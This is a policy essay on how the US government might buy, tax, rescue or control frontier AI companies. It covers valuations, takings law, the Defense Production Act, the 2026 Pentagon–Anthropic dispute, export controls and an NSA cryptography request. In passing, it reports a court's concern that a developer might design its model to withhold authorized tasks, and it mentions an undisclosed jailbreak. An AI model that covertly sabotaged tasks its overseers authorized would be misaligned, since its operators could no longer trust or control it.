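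However, the government would have to get the agents from somewhere, and the strongest models in the country belong to frontier developers, which use some of them internally before releasing them and never release others. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company with that plan has a strong reason to keep its best research model away from a government project that might overtake it.

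METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how much the difference could matter. Suppose a government team and a company start level, with equal computers, but the team improves its models at the old pace and the company at twice that pace. After a year, the team would be behind by a year's progress at the old pace. In practice, the team could move faster than the old pace by renting released models to help with its research. But it would be using older models than the company, and the gap would grow whenever a developer kept its newest model to itself for longer.

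## Taking over the companies: purchase, rescue or seizure

If a government cannot outbid the frontier developers for chips and researchers, it might acquire the developers. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI at early December 2026 prices would cost about $3.4 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government spent in fiscal 2026. The cheaper methods give the state less control, depend on a crash, or rely on legal powers that no court has tested on AI companies.

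| Method | Cost to the government | Legal basis | What the state would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of both companies | about $3.4 trillion | an act of Congress, with just compensation | both companies and their bills for compute |
| 10% stakes in both | about $340 billion, or nothing if the companies donate the shares | agreement with each company | shares, with little say |
| 50% tax payable in stock | no purchase price | Congress's power to tax, untested in this form | half the stock of the largest AI companies |
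| Rescue after a crash | little for the shares, much more for running costs | a bankruptcy sale and an appropriation | the models, chosen contracts and any staff who stay |
| Control of compute | the price of the computing it uses | Defense Production Act, disputed | the only large training runs in the country |
| Seizure without payment | nothing | none under current law | the companies, until a court ruled |

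### The price of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A week later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its value at about $1.2 trillion. By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the $83 offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. That implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion.

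OpenAI's value is harder to establish because its shares don't trade publicly. Private trades implied $908 billion in July, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*. By December OpenAI had lowered its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Even that may be optimistic, since Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, describes the company as caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of new shares for less than earlier investors paid. Taking the target at face value, the two companies would cost:

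$2.18 trillion + $1.25 trillion = $3.43 trillion, or 46% of federal spending of $7.4 trillion

A buyer who wants every share of a company usually has to offer 20% to 40% more than the market price, which would raise the price above $4 trillion. Even without that premium, borrowing the money at 5% would cost about $170 billion a year in interest, more than an entire program the size of the Manhattan Project.

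The government would get some of this back. Buying Anthropic would bring it more than $200 billion in cash, much of it from the November share sale. By Parekh's figures, the two companies' combined sales were running at about $150 billion a year in late November. But the government would also take on their computing contracts. Ortutay (2026) puts Anthropic's at about $900 billion in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, and Parekh puts OpenAI's at $750 billion. These sums should not be added to the price, because investors already allow for them when they value the shares. But if customers left after the takeover, the government would have to cover the contract payments that their revenue was meant to fund.

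Buying Anthropic would be expensive but would give the government few computers, because the company rents nearly all of its machines. The government would also still have competitors, such as Google DeepMind. DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and the government could not buy it separately unless Alphabet agreed to sell or Congress forced a breakup.

### The duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts normally set this at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller when the government took the property. They base the amount on the owner's loss, so the government would not pay extra for a model even if it expected to win a war with it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. Model weights (the numbers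 learned in training) and unpublished training methods probably qualify.

Officials could not lower the purchase price by threatening a takeover. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Virginia Electric and Power* (1961) that a government should not profit when its own plan to take a property reduces the property's value. Owners and officials would still have reason to argue over the price. Valuing Anthropic on November 26 instead of December 4 would change its price by about $1 trillion. After the government took over the bankrupt Penn Central's rail lines in 1976, it needed more than four years to settle the main claim, for $2.1 billion.

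A president could not take over the companies alone. Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, that he needed authority from Congress and did not have it. The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition equipment and plants, with compensation, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The act's remaining powers cover orders and supplies but do not allow the president to take ownership of companies.

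The most radical proposal of 2026 comes from the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who wants the government to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) treats the matter as one of sovereignty, arguing that a few unaccountable men control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction, which is becoming part of the security state. Ackerman points out that people inside the companies put the risk of human extinction above 10%. The main difficulty with his proposal is that the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. The Defense Production Act, which he names as the means, gives no power to confiscate, and a new law that did would still face that requirement. Ackerman mentions that France paid huge sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. The French government had wanted to pay less, but the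 Constitutional Council struck down the first version of the law in January 1982, partly because the compensation was too low.

His political argument doesn't depend on the legal one. If a private company had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, most people would want the state to intervene, whatever its shares cost. But the state could ban the company from training dangerous models without owning it, and a ban would be much cheaper than a purchase.

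### Minority stakes

Buying part of a company is easier, and the government has already done it. In August 2025 it took about 10% of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It used $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that the Commerce Department had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. The government paid $20.47 a share, below the market price of $24.80. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Intel accepted because it needed cash that the government was already holding.

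The AI developers have no comparable grants for the government to convert into shares. At Anthropic's December value, $8.9 billion would buy about 0.4% of the company, and 10% stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would together cost about $340 billion. The terms of a stake matter more than its size. The government's Intel stake gives it a share of any profit but hardly any control. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government obtained a "golden share" that pays no profit but lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. The government paid nothing for this share, because the foreign buyer needed national-security approval.

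On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. OpenAI was willing to donate shares to a public fund, but Anthropic stayed out, Tech Times reported. By July, OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to the government, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, which cites the Financial Times. Five percent of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $170 billion. Owning these stakes would also give the government a financial reason not to regulate the companies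 too hard.

A stake that small would not let the government direct any company's research. This is especially clear at Anthropic. According to its prospectus, a single share, which its co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of directors, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. On June 18 he introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies. The shares would go into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to his office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reported. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the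 shares. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI, which would solve the problem of Google DeepMind being part of a larger company. If half of the industry is worth $7 trillion, buying all of it would cost $14 trillion, or almost two years of federal spending.

Calling the levy a tax matters because the government owes no compensation for taxes. But except for income taxes, the Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes, such as those on property, among the states by population. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court expressly left open whether Congress may tax people's holdings. Shareholders would certainly sue, and might argue that a tax of half their stock is a taking.

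In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders says the government would use its votes, and equal representation on each board, to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. Such a veto could stop a release or slow a project, but it would be less useful for leading one, since the other half of the board could refuse.

The fund would not pay for a state program either. Sanders's office suggests an annual dividend of 5%, or about $350 billion, which would go to the public at a little over $1,000 per person. If the companies paid that out of profits, they would have to pay their other shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow over the year to September was $62 billion.

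Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook how they could benefit civic life. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, praises both of Sanders's goals, public control and a public share of the gains, but rejects half-ownership as the way to reach them.

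### Rescue after a crash

The companies would be far cheaper if investors gave up on them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the government should be ready for that. They think frontier models may never be a good business, because a model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, the best ones are much alike, and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders write, Congress should split each one in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, and the computing side would work like a public utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices.

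Since then investors have moved in the other direction, at least at Anthropic, so the event the proposal plans for may not happen. If it does, there is a workable legal route. In 2009 a new company financed by the Treasury bought General Motors' useful assets from a bankruptcy court in about 40 days and left many of its debts and contracts behind. The government put in about $50 billion and eventually lost about $11 billion. The new owner of a failed AI developer could likewise keep the computing contracts it wanted and reject the rest. Shareholders might legally receive nothing, because their shares would be worth nothing. The companies that had expected hundreds of billions of dollars in rent would bear much of the loss, and would probably lobby for a bailout.

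The plan is weaker on computing hardware because rescuing Anthropic would give the government mainly leases. It would have few data centers to turn into utilities unless it also bought some from the hyperscalers or their creditors.

Schneier and Sanders would also align pay with the civil service, and say that employees who want more can go elsewhere. If a crash wiped out the stock, the average Anthropic employee would go from about $450,000 a year in cash pay and benefits to at most $262,000, a cut of about 42%. Applied to all 5,300 employees, it would save:

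5,300 × ($450,000 − $262,000) ≈ $1.0 billion a year

That is about 1.4% of the $70 billion that Anthropic's commitments require over the next year. The pay rule would save very little and would risk driving away the people Schneier and Sanders most want to keep, whom they call remarkably talented. It also fits badly with their own model, the national laboratories, which can pay above the federal scale.

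Some evidence suggests that most staff would stay after a pay cut of this size. In October 2009 Kenneth Feinberg, whom the Treasury had appointed to set pay at the companies most dependent on bailout money, cut the total pay of their top executives by about half. The following March he reported that about 85% of them had stayed. But their pay was still far above the civil service's, and the financial crisis had left few better jobs. An AI crash might leave more, because Google and Meta have large advertising businesses and could hire the best researchers from a failed rival even in a bad year.

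Britain's rescue of Rolls-Royce is a more encouraging precedent. The cost of developing a new jet engine, the RB211, bankrupted the company in February 1971. The government bought the aircraft-engine business, and a team that included engineers brought back from retirement fixed the design. The engine entered airline service in 1972, and the government sold the company to private investors in 1987. Britain had no other large maker of airliner engines that could hire the staff away, and an engine design stays useful for decades.

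Schneier and Sanders might accept losing some researchers, because they want the public laboratories to train fewer models, share their work and stop pursuing AGI. A rescued company run this way could serve the public well without staying at the frontier, but it would not give the government the lead in AI.

### One national project

The state might also combine the companies' work in a single project without buying their shares. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several ways to start one. The government could nationalize developers, set up its own laboratory, or form a partnership with companies. It could attract companies with money, computing power, data and help with security, or compel them through the Defense Production Act.

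They think the government is likely to try this but should not. The possible failures they list include war, sabotage, losing the lead to China, and building an AI that nobody can control. But they say that having fewer developers would make it easier for the government to stop all of them. They also say that combining rival projects could lengthen the American lead and so leave more time for caution.

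*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* explains how such a project could have the effect of nationalization without formal nationalization. If the president used his power over supplies and services under the Defense Production Act to reserve nearly all large AI clusters for the project, no company could train a frontier model outside it. The companies would keep their shareholders, offices and brands but lose the ability to compete. The paper notes that the act's wording appears to allow this, but that its legality is contested, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the act requires the president to find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

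How much the government would owe the companies depends on how it took control. During the Second World War it took over coal mines to stop a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the owner deserved compensation. The government also ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the gold companies nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines. By analogy, a government that ran its project on a company's chips would have to pay for them, while one that only banned private training runs might not. Epoch AI's calculation of what pooling compute would gain depends on the government using the companies' chips, which is the more expensive option.

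A single country would also have no authority over the foreign factories that make most of the chips and chipmaking tools. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint project with allies, including Taiwan, South Korea and the European Union, and with companies such as TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. The partners would share the cost and the debt. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The national project comes first only on security, and last on avoiding rivalry, war and misuse of power. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety and avoiding those three risks, but last on feasibility, where private companies come first. These are one author's judgments, but the feasibility ranking seems right, since private companies already build frontier models and no allied project exists. Belfield compares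 the allied project to the F-35 fighter program, which he notes is notorious for delays and overruns.

### Control by degrees

A gradual increase in control is probably more likely than any of these takeovers. The government could begin with contracts and reports, then place inspectors inside the companies, require approval for large training runs, and finally choose directors or executives. Some writers call this soft nationalization, and expect officials to add powers as each new danger appears and to buy or seize a company only if everything else has failed. Partial control, they argue, would meet most of the government's security needs for much less money. Barnett and Scher expect the government to start with security help and export controls and only later consider a full project or a softer version of it.

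The US government has taken control of large private companies before. In 2008, when mortgage losses threatened Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of the American mortgage market, a federal regulator took control of both and replaced their chief executives. The Treasury promised them money and received the right to buy 79.9% of their common stock for almost nothing. The companies kept their names, staff and private shareholders, and the arrangement lasted well over a decade.

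The prediction fits the companies' prices and the politics of 2026, when officials discussed modest stakes and no serious proposal to buy a company outright reached Congress. But it assumes that threats will develop slowly enough for officials to respond in steps, and a war or a disaster caused by AI could develop in days. Gradual control would also give the state less than Aschenbrenner's project was meant to. An inspector can delay a training run, but three supervised companies would still have separate clusters and race one another.

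In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization (state ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships), arguing that both replace competition with political choice. He writes that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try them, while a state that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

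His argument is convincing against a single project. The lead in AI has moved repeatedly between companies that made different bets, and in 2024 few officials could have predicted which bets would succeed. The argument is less convincing against a passive stake. The Intel deal did not require officials to choose a chip design, although it gave the government a reason to favor Intel over its rivals. Competition also does not solve the safety problem that Aschenbrenner and Ackerman both raise, since rivalry may itself push companies to take risks.

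### Whether coercion destroys what it seizes

A legally successful takeover might still leave the state with a weaker company. jhallard makes the fullest version of this argument in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay written after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. The author gives no fuller name but reports having spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer. jhallard describes the essay's scenario as a thought experiment with invented details.

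In the scenario, the Pentagon first compels Anthropic to hand over an existing model, which is out of date within months. It then gets the newest model, but that model refuses some military requests, so the government forces the company to train a version that obeys. Employees quietly stop working late, and the training takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and others have to take over systems they don't fully understand. Investors see that the state can requisition what they paid for, so the company struggles to raise money for the computers it has promised to rent. The government rescues it in return for board seats, and security clearances divide the staff. Customers leave for better models, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

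The essay's main claim is that much of a developer's value lies in unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments to trust and why a training run went wrong. A court can transfer chips, weights and code to a new owner, but it can't order a researcher to explain everything or try hard. Researchers in California can also leave easily, because state law generally voids agreements not to work for a competitor.

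A government that removed an AI company's popular chief executive could face a threat of mass resignation. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. After a strike at Venezuela's state oil company in 2002 and 2003, the government dismissed about 18,000 employees, nearly half the workforce, including many engineers and managers. By most outside estimates, oil output never fully recovered, though later underinvestment also contributed. Losing staff could harm an AI company more, because AI research depends more on constant invention than oil production does.

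Other evidence goes against the scenario. OpenAI lost its chief scientist, its technology chief, its research chief and a leader of its safety work during 2024, and still released some of the strongest models of that year and the next. They left voluntarily, with no government giving orders, but the case suggests that a large developer can lose several senior researchers without beginning to collapse.

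The predicted financial spiral has not appeared either. The essay puts the developers' valuations at about 25 times revenue and predicts that a public fight with the government would reduce them. Anthropic had that fight in February, raised $65 billion in May and went public in November. At its December share price, it was worth about 27 times the $81 billion annual revenue rate that Parekh reported. The first step on the ladder evidently did not frighten investors. They might react differently if the government forced changes in a model or appointed directors, which is where the serious damage begins in the essay's scenario.

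One reply to the essay is that the state would keep the machines and the weights. The essay accepts that another developer could put a seized data center to work within weeks, and the chips would stay useful for years, though at the pace of 2025 the weights would lose their lead within about two months. Those assets might satisfy a government that wanted a model for a particular military job, but one that wanted to stay ahead would need the researchers within a few months.

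The essay's scenario also assumes that only one company comes under pressure, so its staff can go to rivals. If the government controlled most of the country's compute, researchers who resigned could not join a frontier training run at another American company. They could retire, do different work or join a foreign employer, though the government would try hard to prevent the last. Many might therefore stay, but they might not work well, and many are rich enough to retire.

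Keeping pay at its present level would remove one reason for employees to leave, and a government that could afford the company could easily afford its payroll. But if the government paid the market price, employees would receive cash for their shares and lose their main financial reason to stay. If it paid less, they would have a grievance. Private buyers usually give employees a reason to stay by converting unvested shares into cash paid over several years, and Congress could authorize the same. That would help keep people who work mainly for money, but it would do less to keep those who joined because they believed in the company's mission. According to the essay, the second group is likely to leave first.

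The essay itself gives the best reason to doubt that the staff will always have this power, which is that developers are trying to automate research. A company that depends on 15 executives and thousands of AI agents is easier for a government to control than one that depends on 200 people who can walk out. The government might therefore get more by waiting, but buying Anthropic would cost about 35 times as much in December 2026 as it would have in March 2025.

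## The interventions of 2026: slowing and redirecting private developers

In 2026 the federal government changed what the leading AI companies sold, to whom and when, without building a frontier model or buying a share in a developer. It used purchasing decisions, export controls and private requests, all of which cost very little. But the delays it imposed on new models lasted only weeks, and the company that resisted most openly kept its terms.

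| Step | Main cost to the government | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Anthropic, February and March | replacing Claude, two lawsuits | Anthropic kept its limits; rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 12 | officials' time | two models withdrawn for 19 days |
| Pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6, June | officials' time | first release limited to vetted organizations |
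| Reported request on cryptography research, late 2026 | officials' time | companies restricted access to their findings but announced no pause |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the military used the model, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

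In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations. On January 9, 2026, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

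Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

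The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave those that depended on them, like the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within a week, Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security and others had begun cutting off access. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the models.

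The negotiations never fully stopped. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, had written the memo justifying Anthropic's designation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially the most powerful step the government took in 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Anthropic rents nearly all its computers. If those companies had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing capacity without the government buying or seizing anything. That loss would also have destroyed a developer the government was still trying to hire.

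### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, so no court has ruled on it. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein analyzed it at the time in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He distinguishes the act's power to put government orders ahead of others from its power to make companies accept contracts and to allocate goods and services. Agencies routinely use the priority power, including for software. They have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminum.

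| Demand on a developer | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Reports on training and safety tests | President Biden required these in 2023 under a separate part of the act |
| Priority access to an existing model | well established |
| An existing model without the contract's limits on use | disputed, with the wording slightly in the government's favor |
| A retrained model that no longer refuses | doubtful |
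| A product the company has never made | doubtful |

The dispute over Claude fell in the middle of this range. The government could argue that it wanted the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. The act gives the president very broad power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service, that it sells no customer a version without them, and that the government was therefore ordering a new product. By default, the regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply.

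Retraining is harder to defend. Claude has learned to refuse some requests, and removing those refusals means training a different model. The government's best argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing certain critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been skeptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague laws, and it used that reasoning to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. A developer might also argue that choosing what a model will refuse is speech protected by the First Amendment. In a similar case in 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker law, so the comparison is limited.

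A crash program would need a developer's researchers to work on new systems for years, which is far more than retraining one model. The act's clearest power is to give the government priority for an existing product, and that would only speed up access to what the company already sells. Congress also has to renew the act periodically, and the extension in force during the dispute ran only to September 2026.

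Refusing such an order is a crime, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and ask a court within days to suspend it. Rozenshtein points out that the threat of an order can be enough if the company believes it, but Anthropic didn't give way. The Pentagon gained more from competition among suppliers than from compulsion, because it got its terms from the other leading developers. They had reportedly agreed to those terms for unclassified work before the deadline. xAI had agreed for classified work too, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban.

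### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, it challenged the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and a designation under a 2010 military purchasing law. The D.C. Circuit appeals court reviewed a separate exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in California on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's case relied on Michael's four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the evidence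 showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He found "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in Pentagon systems as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, Neomi Rao, the other judge in the majority, had called the model "a fundamental black box" (reported in Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical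 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The fear that Katsas described concerns how Anthropic designs future models, so the company's lack of remote access doesn't fully address it. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but tests can miss problems. But the same reasoning would apply to any developer's model, since nobody can yet inspect a large model and list everything it will do. The California court observed that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI. Anthropic differed from other developers in that officials no longer trusted it.

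Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute sides with the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker reason to bar a defense contractor's accountants from using it.

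Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but cannot impose the wider boycott. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

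The litigation constrained the government, but slowly. Anthropic won in California exactly six months after the ban, and five days before the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. In a war, a developer might therefore be subject to an unlawful order for months before a court removed it.

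Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Yet its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the ban. Government purchases were small enough, and private demand strong enough, that losing federal business did not visibly slow the company's growth.

### The June order and the export controls

The government's methods changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. On June 2, Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", as Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, describes. It invites developers of the most capable models to give the government access up to 30 days before release, so that officials can run classified tests. The White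 House had pulled back an earlier draft in May that asked for 90 days. The final order rules out a licensing requirement, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Officials said they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, but gave no details. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

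The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company with millions of online users cannot quickly check their citizenship, which probably explains why Anthropic withdrew both models from Americans as well as foreigners.

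On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations. OpenAI confirmed the same day that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. It said it did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", according to the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor. OpenAI was not under an export order, but it had just seen Anthropic placed under one. Anthropic's models returned to general use on July 1.

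The restriction lasted 19 days, about a third of the average interval between leading models in 2025. The government needed no appropriation, competition or new staff to impose it. By comparison, the CHIPS office took 25 months to sign its first award. The government can stop a company much faster than it can fund one because the executive branch already has the necessary powers and the company bears nearly all the cost.

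The same speed is a weakness when officials are wrong. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the June actions an overreaction to foreseeable problems. In comments to Politico reported by PYMNTS, a business news site, he described the approval process as "almost vibes-based" and said the administration had not hired the experts it needed.

### Whether this is licensing

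Officials finished the framework in early August and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported that in November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the arrangement as licensing in practice, although the order states that it is not.

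That description fits the largest developers. A company must have a license before it sells a licensed product, and a developer that ignored the voluntary process after June would risk an export order on the day of release. But an ordinary licensing law sets criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Without those, companies can't know in advance what will pass, and it is hard to hold officials to their earlier decisions.

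Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that industries often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest and that this arrangement may give both the White House and the companies more power. A developer with cleared staff and a good relationship with the testers may get its models approved quickly, while a small rival waits. Officials also gain influence over products they could not have built.

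For a government that wants to lead AI development, advance access matters more than the delay. The 30 days may not slow a company at all if it runs its own final tests during that time. Officials would see the best models before the public did and could learn which military tasks the models were good at, but they would not learn how to train one.

### The cryptography request

By the end of 2026 the government was trying to influence research as well as releases. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes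 and protects American ones, reportedly feared that China would steal the work.

In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and confine any future work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but found it unclear whether every company had complied. On December 8, the NSA pushed back on these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

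In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose. The weaknesses don't affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers and, according to the companies, posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

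The government probably got much of what it wanted, whatever it asked for. Its position was strong because the companies also feared theft and would have been blamed for a disaster. They might resist more if asked to stop a profitable product.

Secrecy can only delay discovery, since others can find the same mathematical weakness independently. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The value of the restriction therefore depends on how quickly everyone else changes their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Hospitals, banks and government offices with old equipment will find it difficult to match that pace.

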